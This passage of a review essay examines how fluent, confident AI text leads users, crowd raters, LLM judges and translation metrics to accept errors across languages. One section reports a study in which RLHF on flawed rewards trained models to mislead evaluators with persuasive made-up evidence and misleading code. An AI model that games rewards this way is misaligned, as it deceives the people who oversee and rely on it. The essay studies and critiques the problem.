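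The Japanese figure is 1.57 times the English one. People's greater reliance in Japanese accounts for a factor of 1.19, and the model's higher error rate for a factor of 1.32. Even if the model were as accurate in Japanese as in English, the risk for Japanese users would still be about a fifth higher.

Users relied on strongly worded answers less in French than in English, which can offset a model's extra errors. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong more often in French, but the risk of users relying on its wrong answers was almost the same in both languages. German users were also slightly more cautious than English users, but this helped them much less because two thirds of the model's strongly worded German answers were wrong.

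### Weaknesses of the measure

The chance that someone accepts a wrong answer, given that it is strongly worded, is exactly

$$p(\text{rely, incorrect} \mid \text{strong}) = p(\text{rely} \mid \text{incorrect, strong}) \times p(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{strong})$$

Rathi and colleagues replace the first term on the right with p(rely | strong), the reliance rate for all strongly worded answers. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants in the experiment could not treat the two differently, because they never saw the answers. A real user who sees the wrong answer "Suva" may remember that Suva is in Fiji and not rely on it. Without the assumption, the two Japanese percentages for GPT-4o are consistent with any risk from 0%, if users reject every wrong answer, to 14.85%, if they accept them all.

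The product would be too high if users catch some errors, which seems likely on familiar subjects, but it could also be too low. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, found that participants agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. Some participants who trusted the chatbot also used it to check its own answers.

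The error rates come from academic exams and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so multiplying them mixes two kinds of question. The product also counts every accepted error as overreliance and leaves out what users gain from right answers. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and someone who only wants to settle a quiz question might reasonably rely on them.

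A bigger problem is that the models didn't use these phrases spontaneously. GPT-4o followed the format and included one for 29% of the English questions and 89% of the French ones, so its error rates in the two languages may come from very different sets of questions. The worked examples also didn't show the models how to match their wording to how reliable their answers were. One example uses "There is a possibility that it is D" for the answer that the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact allowed Germany and the Soviet Union to invade Poland, which is hardly in doubt.

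The Llama results suggest that this matters. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a version of the same exam, it got 19% of the English questions wrong. In Rathi and colleagues' study, 36% of its most confidently worded answers were wrong, nearly twice that rate, although such answers should be wrong less often than average. The prompt may have made the model less accurate, or the model may have attached strong phrases to its answers more or less at random. In German, the small Llama's strongly worded answers were wrong 77% of the time, about what guessing among four options would give. The Llama figures are therefore a poor guide to what a user would see in an ordinary chat. The reliance rates hold up better because they don't depend on the models' accuracy.

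### Why hedging did not protect Japanese users

The models used more markers of uncertainty in Japanese than in the other four languages, but participants relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones, whether the phrases were strong, moderate or weak. Each participant answered in both languages, so a general willingness to trust AI can't explain the difference.

The likely explanation is that Japanese speakers hedge more by convention. Many of GPT-4o's weak Japanese phrases end in *to omou* ("I think") or *darō* ("probably"), which speakers can use to soften a statement out of politeness even when they are sure. If people use these endings whether or not they have doubts, readers learn to ignore them, even when a model's answer really is doubtful. Japanese raters marked such phrases as weak when the researchers asked how certain they sounded, yet other Japanese speakers were fairly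 willing to act on them.

Dictionary meaning is an unreliable guide in other languages too. The study counts the French *c'est sûrement* as strong, but in everyday French it often means only "most likely". Participants saw only five strong phrases per language, so one or two ambiguous ones could noticeably shift a language's average.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how models use words like "possible" and "likely" with a collection of findings on how people understand them. The models attached substantially different levels of certainty to these words. A developer who wants honest hedges therefore has to check both what a phrase means in the model's output and how readers of each language act on it.

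The researchers also tested plain openings with no marker, such as "The answer is…". People relied on these less in French and German than in English. The measure of overreliance risk excludes plain answers, although chatbots often state facts this way.

French, German and Japanese all have plenty of training text, so the study has no results for low-resource languages, where competence gaps are widest. The participants were also advanced English speakers who could have asked a model their questions in English. Extending the study to low-resource languages would require new translations and enough bilinguals online, who are easy to find for French but hard to find for Fijian. It would also require a model that reliably follows the format and produces a marker. Even in Mandarin, the small Llama did so only 1% of the time.

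### Changing the style of the answer

All the phrases in that experiment were well formed, so it tested confident wording rather than fluency. Dialect experiments come closer to testing fluency, because they change the language of an answer while people do the same kind of task. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang watched two short videos and answered questions about easily missed details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant gave suggestions in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and the researchers told them that they would earn points for accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones.

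Speakers of African American English and speakers of Queer slang both relied more on an assistant that used standard English than on one that talked like them, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard assistant more and found it less frustrating. Speakers of Queer slang had no significant preference between the two, and felt more as if someone was there when the assistant used slang.

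Poor imitation might be one reason people trusted the dialect less, but it is probably not the only one. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) found that Black Americans judged model-written African American English to be about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, provided the model had suitable instructions and examples. They also surveyed 104 Black Americans, who tended to want mainstream English from models in formal settings and were more open to African American English in casual ones. An assistant that answers test questions in dialect may therefore seem out of place. Some people may also be offended when a company's software imitates their community. Readers of a smaller language could likewise have views on which variety a machine should write, regardless of whether its grammar is right.

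In two other experiments, a smoother or more natural manner did not consistently increase trust in a system. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), 56 people did a task with a voice assistant that either spoke smoothly or hesitated. Ratings of the smooth assistant's competence and dependability fell during the task, while ratings of the hesitant one stayed the same. People may have expected more from the smooth speaker and been disappointed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied how human a chatbot's style was for users around the world, and measured trust by how many points they gave it in a game with real rewards. The more human style didn't raise trust overall, although its effects varied between groups of users.

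Hesitating aloud differs from writing bad grammar, and a less human style can still be fluent. A direct test would give speakers of a smaller language the same chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, in both good and clumsy prose, and let them choose whether to act on each answer or check it. None of the chatbot experiments here did this. Xiao and colleagues came close with their museum visitors, but they used translations from Spanish into English.

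### Carrying an impression from one language to another

Bilingual users can also judge a model by how it performs in a language they know well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, studied whether people carry such impressions from one language to another. They asked 32 bilinguals in writing-related jobs to write two charity advertisements, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from the small Llama 3.1 model. Half started in English and half in Spanish. In the researchers' own checks, the model followed instructions worse in Spanish.

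People who wrote in English first used the model's drafting feature 28 times for the English advertisement, while those who had already worked with it in Spanish used it only 10 times. The model was the same and its English was no worse, so Biswas and colleagues conclude that a poor experience in Spanish had discouraged the second group. They call this a violation of choice independence, the principle that an experience with one task shouldn't affect a choice about an unrelated one. But the behavior isn't obviously irrational, because people who have just watched a system struggle in Spanish have learned something about the system, though not very much about its English.

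The Spanish results are more relevant to misplaced trust. Writers who had started in English used the drafting feature significantly more for their Spanish advertisement than writers who had started in Spanish. If the model's good English made them expect good Spanish, then a model's performance in its best language can lead bilingual users to trust its output in a weaker one. Monolingual readers don't have this reason for trust because they can judge only the text in their own language.

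However, the experiment is small, and its result has another possible explanation. The English-first group used the feature more in both languages, as we would expect if a few keen AI users had been placed in that group by chance, whatever they thought of the model's Spanish. The researchers also didn't ask the writers to judge accuracy. The English-first group's English advertisements were closer to the model's text, but the Spanish advertisements barely differed between groups, so the extra use of the feature in Spanish had little apparent effect on the finished work.

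### Do speakers notice that a model is weaker in their language?

*Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey by Cohere, a company that develops language models. Of the respondents whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% said they switch to another language, usually English, when they use AI. The most common reason was that they thought the answers were better and more accurate. But only 81 people responded, about half worked in technology or engineering, and most were fluent in English. They had volunteered through social media and research networks for a survey on AI's cultural gaps, so they had probably thought about the problem more than most users.

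In Swinehart, Nguyen and Yeh (2025), *A protocol for evaluating AI chatbots' capabilities for low-resource language teachers*, 46 instructors of 26 languages gave Microsoft's Copilot a set of teaching tasks and rated the results. They rated it higher in languages with more resources, though teachers of low-resource languages still generally found its output potentially useful. Teachers are trained to spot language mistakes, so they are likely to notice clumsy writing that others miss. The study averaged fewer than two teachers per language, so its ratings are weak evidence about any one language.

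Users' behaviour roughly fits these reports. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Copilot in mid-2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally lower than the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Asia and Africa, it tended to be higher. Languages in which models scored poorly on an academic exam hardly appeared in the logs, and African languages were almost absent.

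People might have avoided those languages because the answers were bad, or because they had gone to school in English. Schooling was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones, and a student with an English assignment has good reason to ask about it in English. Early users were probably also more educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. Daepp and Slaughter say that their data can't establish a cause. Copilot and the models behind it have also changed since 2024.

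In *RealityTest* (2026), most participants whose main language was Hindi said they used AI in English, while Spanish speakers mostly used Spanish, even though both languages have hundreds of millions of speakers.

The same split occurs within individual people on Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands. Most islanders use Dutch, English, Spanish and Papiamentu, a Creole with at most about 350,000 speakers and a different spelling on each island. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues surveyed 42 students there for *Beyond Bilingual* (2026). Most spoke Papiamentu with family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch was the most common choice at university (60%), but 67% named English as their language for AI. When the students chatted with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4, English dominated, even in a conversation about local food. One student answered "Speak Papiamentu!" after writing in Papiamentu and getting a reply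 in Spanish, an error that any speaker can see however good the Spanish is.

Bush and colleagues suggest that the students may have assumed, rightly, that the chatbot works best in English. But they didn't ask whether the students trusted answers more in one language than another. The chatbot also opened every conversation in English, which may have encouraged students to reply in English.

Trust also differs between language groups for reasons that have little to do with a model's quality. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026), Chinese and Spanish speakers compared their own revisions of translated emergency messages with revisions by generative AI. At first, the Chinese speakers expected the AI to do better than they would, while the Spanish speakers expected it to do worse. The AI's Chinese version of an instruction about doorways was barely satisfactory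 in how well people could understand and follow it, yet 44% of participants thought it was better than their own, and another 27% thought it was as good. These participants could read Chinese well and had just worked on the same message. The study presents their judgments as evidence of too much trust, though some may have been modest about their own writing.

People may also know that a model is generally weaker in their language without noticing that a particular answer is wrong. Those who know English can act on that general knowledge by switching to English, which avoids the weaker answers. People who know no English can't switch, so they depend most on judging each answer as it comes. These surveys and logs provide the least evidence about them, because most respondents knew English and the logs show only which language people wrote in.

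Switching to a foreign language also has drawbacks. Muda and colleagues found that people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones in a foreign language. The chatbot's answers may also be worse. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real English prompts for writing tasks at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The answers mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality, though not its misspellings. A learner who writes to a chatbot in simple, awkward English may therefore get a weaker answer, in plainer English, than a native speaker would, and she is less likely to notice the difference.

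## Bilingual evaluators, crowd workers and LLM judges

Most readers in these experiments had no good way to check what they read. Developers and researchers also pay people to judge models' output, and many of these evaluators know both languages or have time to look up facts. If good writing sways them too, readers' inability to check is only part of the problem. Knowing some of the source language is not enough, since museum visitors with some Spanish missed errors of meaning in Xiao and colleagues' study. Paid evaluators often know more, but they work quickly, and what they notice depends partly on the questions they are given.

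### Three ways to collect a judgment

In the simplest form, evaluators give a single score, for example from 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. Each evaluator decides how much a missing "not" matters compared with an awkward phrase, and the score doesn't show what she decided.

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two outputs and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. This is usually easier than scoring each one, and researchers can turn thousands of comparisons into a ranking. But the preferred output may still be poor, and an evaluator who can't tell which of two answers is right may choose by style or length.

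In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the evaluator marks every error in a translation, with its type (such as omission, mistranslation or grammar) and severity. A formula then adds up the penalties, which in one common version are one point for a minor error and five for a major one. If an evaluator marked Virginia's "no es necesaria" as a major mistranslation, the translation would lose five points, however well it read, while a faithful version with two slightly clumsy phrases would lose only two. These fixed weights limit how far good style can make up for a wrong meaning, but the evaluator still has to notice the error and recognise it as major.

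### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their evidence came from bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

Two groups challenged the claim that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the system's output with human translations. The translators had no significant preference when they judged the adequacy of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole articles. Some errors can be seen only across sentences, such as a name translated one way in the first sentence and another way in the third.

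Toral, Castilho and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, which makes it easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, evaluators rated the human translations higher than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

Fluency didn't fully explain the crowd workers' verdict, which also depended on who judged, how much text they saw and which texts the organisers chose. The professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study preferred the human translations for fluency, even when judging single sentences.

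Freitag and colleagues (2021) then compared methods on a larger scale, using the leading systems from the 2020 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Professional translators marked errors in whole documents with MQM. Their ranking put the human translations first and differed clearly from the official one, which was based on single scores and placed several machine systems above some of the human translations. Professionals who gave only single scores came closer to the MQM ranking than crowd workers did, so expertise seems to matter as well as the scoring method.

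WMT has since moved toward marking errors. In 2025, its organisers had professional annotators judge about half of the 30 language pairs. For most of these, the annotators highlighted each error, labelled it minor or major without naming its type, and then gave an overall score. For two pairs, they used full MQM. The first method, which is quicker, makes annotators look for specific errors before they score, but lets them decide how much each error counts.

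### Crowd workers and confident answers

Chatbot developers mostly rely on single scores and pairwise choices. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what such scores capture, using only English text and native English speakers. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

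Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Only about 1% of the texts had grammar or spelling errors, which is too few to show how much clumsy writing would have lowered it.

The researchers also mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though being off topic doesn't make a text less factual and the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Apparently, the workers' general impression of an answer affected how they judged its facts. A good first impression could therefore also hide errors.

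In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. Workers again marked errors one type at a time, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowd workers (%) | Factual errors, researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
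| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Workers reported half as many factual errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, while the researchers found slightly more. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. They also admit that they weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between the workers' and researchers' error rates is too wide for these problems to account for, at least for the ordinary and assertive answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

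Hosking and colleagues also varied the complexity of the language, which bears more directly on polished prose. Workers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers in simple words and 4.4% of answers in complex, technical language, which is not a significant difference. The researchers themselves found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. Complex language, unlike a confident tone, therefore didn't make the workers noticeably more lenient.

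### Native speakers in ten Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 judgments from native speakers of ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Odia. The evaluators worked for Karya, a data company that recruits largely from rural and marginalised communities. They judged answers from 30 models to questions about health, finance and local culture, such as why film actors rise in politics in the states around Karnataka but not in Karnataka. Native speakers wrote the questions separately for each language rather than translating an English test.

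Evaluators compared answers in pairs and also rated individual answers for language, task quality and hallucination. GPT-4 also did both tasks. Using an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, is much cheaper than having three native speakers evaluate each answer.

When the human ratings showed that both answers in a pair contained hallucinations, human evaluators still picked a winner 53% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. Picking a winner isn't necessarily a mistake, because one hallucination can be worse than another, or one answer can be more useful despite its errors. But the form included a tie option for equally bad answers. Watts and colleagues also looked at examples and found that a confidently presented hallucination was more likely to mislead GPT-4.

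The human figure may partly reflect the evaluation format. Evaluators found pairwise comparison easier because they didn't have to assess every aspect of an answer. Rating hallucination took longer because they had to search online, and some found the concept tricky. In pairwise comparison, they could skip the search, which was the step most likely to expose a well-written falsehood.

Agreement between people and GPT-4 also depended on whether they compared two answers or rated one at a time. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In pairwise comparisons, kappa was 0.54 among people and 0.49 between people and GPT-4. In single ratings, it was 0.49 among people but only 0.31 between people and GPT-4, and 0.24 on the cultural questions. GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did, missed hallucinations and was worse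 at spotting grammatical mistakes. People were also better at judging the quality of the answer separately from the quality of the language, which evaluators must do to avoid being misled by fluency.

GPT-4 is now an old model. The study also had only 20 questions per language, so its rankings could change with different questions.

### LLM judges in smaller languages

Researchers have the most reason to use LLM judges in languages with few human evaluators, but models also tend to be weakest in those languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language, but not always in the language that needed checking. For example, one team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian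 and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. The review also cites a study by Hada and colleagues in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when human opinions differed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. An unchecked LLM judge could therefore overrate a model in the languages where it most needs scrutiny.

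*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compares LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Three native speakers rated 100 texts by six models for grammar, coherence and correctness of language. Three small LLM judges, with seven or eight billion parameters each, scored the models' texts on the same criteria. The judges' scores correlated with the native speakers' at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of language. The last correlation is not significantly different from zero.

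| Model that wrote the texts | Language correctness, native speakers (1–5) | Language correctness, LLM judges (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.82 | 2.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.24 | 2.58 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.70 | 2.16 |

Native speakers rated YandexGPT, a model trained largely on Russian, well above GPT-2 base, an old and very small model. The LLM judges rated GPT-2 base slightly higher. The judges' average scores across all models and criteria also fell in a narrower range, from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with 1.16 to 3.82 for the native speakers. In pairwise comparison, the judges preferred Mistral to YandexGPT, and the native speakers again disagreed.

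The judges could hardly tell good Bashkir from bad, so their mistakes probably didn't come from a preference for fluent writing. A developer who used these judges to choose a model could pick one with faults that any Bashkir speaker would notice.

The study is small, with only 11 rated texts each from YandexGPT and Mistral. Arabov and Khaybullina also used judges that run on modest hardware. Much stronger models exist, and the results don't show how well those models would judge Bashkir.

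### Consistency across languages

Another way to test a judge is to give it the same answer in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models this way on five tasks in 25 languages. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and particularly poor consistency in low-resource languages, and conclude that the models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output.

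That average makes the judges sound more erratic than they were. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often two verdicts agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Every answer in the test was a reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 gave that verdict 97.67% of the time. Chance alone would then produce agreement of $0.9767^2 + 0.0233^2$, or about 95.4%. The reported kappa of 0.14 means that its verdicts in two languages actually agreed about 96% of the time. On a summarisation task, GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54, but accepted only 66% of the reference summaries, and by the same calculation its verdicts agreed only about 79% of the time.

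Because the study included no wrong answers, it also can't show whether judges accept fluent errors. A judge that approved everything would have scored perfectly on accuracy. Fu and Liu chose reference answers so that the content would match exactly across languages, and they note that parallel sets of wrong answers are hard to obtain. The judges did reject good answers in some languages and accept them in others, which is a problem for anyone comparing a model's scores across languages. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts made its grades somewhat more consistent on the two tasks where Fu and Liu tried it.

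The judges in Burkert and colleagues' round-trip translation test don't need to know the smaller language, because they compare one English text with another. But a developer can't use the test to check whether a chatbot's own answer in Fijian is true.

### From ratings to training

Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings of a model's answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters reward good writing more reliably than they penalize errors, the training will do the same.

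Even a slight bias can have a large effect. Imagine that a model can answer a question in only two ways, one fluent but wrong and the other clumsy but right. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the fluent one. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, the best the model can do for its reward is to change the odds between the two answers as follows:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{fluent, wrong})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{clumsy, right})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{fluent, wrong})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{clumsy, right})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

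$\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If 60% of raters prefer the fluent answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last term is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that gave the fluent, wrong answer 10% of the time before training would give it about 86% of the time afterwards. If only 40% of raters preferred that answer, the same training would almost eliminate it.

Real models can usually write many other answers, including one that is both fluent and right, which raters would like best. Training can then teach the model to write that answer. When the model can't produce a correct answer, training may only improve its prose. The same biased ratings should therefore do more harm in a language where the model can answer fewer questions correctly. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of these studies tested it across languages.

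Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the basic mechanism in English. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check programs. Evaluators judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

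| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their output more often. On the reading task, with the first training reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, worse than guessing at random. They had reason to try, since a correct verdict earned them twice as much as a wrong one.

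Wen and colleagues found that before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which was a warning sign to readers. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. This greater persuasiveness removes warning signs just as better grammar does. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed reward rather than the training method itself.

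The evaluators could see the source passage in their own language, but they had only three minutes for each reading question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The researchers point out that members of the public often spend about a minute on a rating.

Ratings can also affect the text a model is trained on. Before translating their web corpus, Idahl and colleagues asked one native speaker in each of seven languages to rate six translation systems on the same ten documents. The scale emphasised fluency, though raters also took off points for invented, repeated or missing text. The researchers dropped four systems based on these ratings and used the other two to produce trillions of words of training text. The top-rated system also did well in public rankings, so they probably chose well. But a scale like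 this could favour a system that writes smoothly and gets small facts wrong, and models trained on its translations would then learn those errors.

### Does marking each error solve the problem?

The most hopeful view is that the bias comes from cheap evaluation, and that trained bilinguals who mark errors one by one avoid it. The history of machine translation supports this. Professionals saw differences that crowd workers missed, and marking errors changed which systems ranked highest. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowd workers who first checked a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. They think trained, well-paid annotators would remove at least part of the bias.

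The form alone is not enough, though. The workers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers were already marking errors by type and had been told to look things up. They lacked training, and perhaps the time or motivation to check every claim.

Professional translators have an easier task when they check a translation, because the source text gives them everything they need to judge its meaning, apart from the occasional technical term. A chatbot's answer about a medicine has no source text to check against, so a trained linguist who speaks perfect Yoruba may catch every grammatical mistake and still miss a wrong dose. Evaluating such answers requires knowledge of the subject as well as the language, and people with both are hard to find in the languages where models are weakest.

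The reply is therefore convincing for translation between languages with many professionals, but much less so for chatbot answers in small languages. It is also unclear whether more detailed marking would stop training from making errors more persuasive. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether each output was correct, and left detailed feedback for others to test.

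## Automatic quality estimation and fluent errors

A service that translates millions of sentences can't pay a bilingual evaluator to check each one. Quality estimation software can score a sentence from the source and the translation alone, so it doesn't need a human translation for comparison. But developers usually train the software on human scores, and if the evaluators missed errors in fluent translations, it may learn to score such translations too highly.

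### From two sentences to a score

Older automatic metrics compare the output with a human translation, known as a reference. BLEU counts the runs of words that the two share, and chrF counts the runs of characters. These metrics work on a test set, but a clinic can't use them to check a new leaflet, because it has no human translation to compare with.

Quality estimation scores a translation by comparing it with the source text instead of a reference translation. COMETKiwi, one of the best such systems in 2022, passes the source and the translation through a multilingual language model, which turns them into numbers that represent their content. A final layer converts those numbers into a score. COMETKiwi's developers trained the whole model to predict human scores, including scores of WMT translations from 2017 to 2019.

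Other systems also mark errors. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a model that labels each token (a word or part of a word) as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It joins neighbouring faulty tokens into a span and gives the span its most severe label. It then adds up penalties for the spans and combines the total with direct estimates of the sentence's quality. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes separate Google systems for scoring and marking errors. MetricX-25 produces a score, and GemSpanEval lists errors, each with some surrounding words to show where it is.

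A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general language model. One prompt in *FairQE* (2026) tells the model to list every error, start from 100, and take off 15 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

### A missing "no"

Suppose a clinic writes "You do not need to fast before the test", and translation software renders it as "Necesita ayunar antes del análisis", which means "You need to fast before the test". The Spanish is fluent and the advice is plausible, so a patient who can't read English has no reason to doubt it.

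The error would barely lower a simple overlap score, such as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference is "No necesita ayunar antes del análisis", the wrong translation scores 10/11, or 0.91. A correct translation with different wording, "No hace falta estar en ayunas antes del análisis", scores only 8/15, or 0.53.

A score based on the output alone could also favour the wrong version. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) separates fluency from accuracy with probabilities. If $x$ is the source and $y$ the translation, then $p(y)$, how probable the translation is as a piece of text, stands for fluency. How probable the source is given the translation, $p(x \mid y)$, stands for accuracy. Bayes' rule connects them:

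$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Clinics probably tell patients to fast more often than they tell them they don't need to. Suppose, then, that $p(y)$ is two in a billion for the wrong Spanish sentence and one in a billion for the right one. A score that leaves out the source favours the wrong sentence by 2 to 1. Suppose also that the English source has a probability of 1 in 10 given the right translation and 1 in 10,000 given the wrong one. Multiplying these probabilities by $p(y)$ favours the right translation by 500 to 1.

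With the *FairQE* prompt, the translation gets 100 if the language model fails to detect the missing "no", and 85 if it detects the error and labels it critical. Even 85 looks like a good mark for an instruction with its meaning reversed. The prompt allows the model to adjust a clearly misleading total, but a reader would learn more from the list of errors than from the number.

### Hiding the source

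Recent WMT evaluations combine accuracy and fluency in a single human score, with more weight on accuracy. In much of the text that people have scored, the inaccurate translations are probably also less fluent, so a quality estimation model can predict much of the score from fluency alone. This shortcut fails when the model has to choose among translations of the same sentence, where *Simpson's Paradox* finds that more fluent translations tend to be less accurate.

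Researchers can test for the shortcut by hiding the source. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (2023) trained a model to predict a translation's BLEU score without the reference. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 55.5% with only the translation, 55.3% with only the source, and 56.5% with both, so comparing the two texts added almost nothing. With the source alone, the model was presumably estimating how hard the sentence was to translate. According to the paper, Sun, Guzmán and Specia found the same problem in other quality estimation systems in 2020.

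But this model was weak in general. Even when it had both the translation and the reference, which together fully determine the BLEU score, the correlation was only 61.5%. A model that can't learn to compare two texts in the same language is unlikely to learn to compare texts in different languages.

WMT now includes models with hidden information as a routine check. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic evaluators with human scores. It measured how well each evaluator could identify the better of two translation systems overall, and the better of two translations of the same passage. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement with people.

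| Evaluator | Information it uses | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |

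Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its 0.509 is roughly the system-level score of an evaluator with no useful information. COMETKiwi scored barely higher, and the model that used only the translation beat COMETKiwi on both measures.

COMETKiwi's weak result could be because some teams tune their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which makes those metrics less informative. But when Lavie and colleagues recalculated the results for a selection of systems, COMETKiwi's score rose only to 0.551, while the translation-only model's rose to 0.684.

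GPT-4.1 was excellent at ranking systems, where errors in individual scores average out over many passages. On single passages, it agreed with people no better than the translation-only model did. Someone deciding whether to trust one leaflet needs accurate judgments of single passages.

Fluency alone predicted a good deal of the human scores in this test. That could be because clumsy passages were also inaccurate, or because the annotators rewarded good prose. The results don't prove that COMETKiwi or GPT-4.1 ignored the source. To test that, researchers need translations that are equally well written but differ in meaning.

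### Challenge sets

To build a challenge set, researchers take good translations, change one thing in each, and check whether the score falls as much as it should. *DEMETR* (2022) does this for translation metrics in general, with changes as slight as an added punctuation mark. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021) does it for quality estimation. For several years, WMT has invited researchers to contribute challenge sets. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues listed fluent but irrelevant content among what still misleads automatic evaluators.

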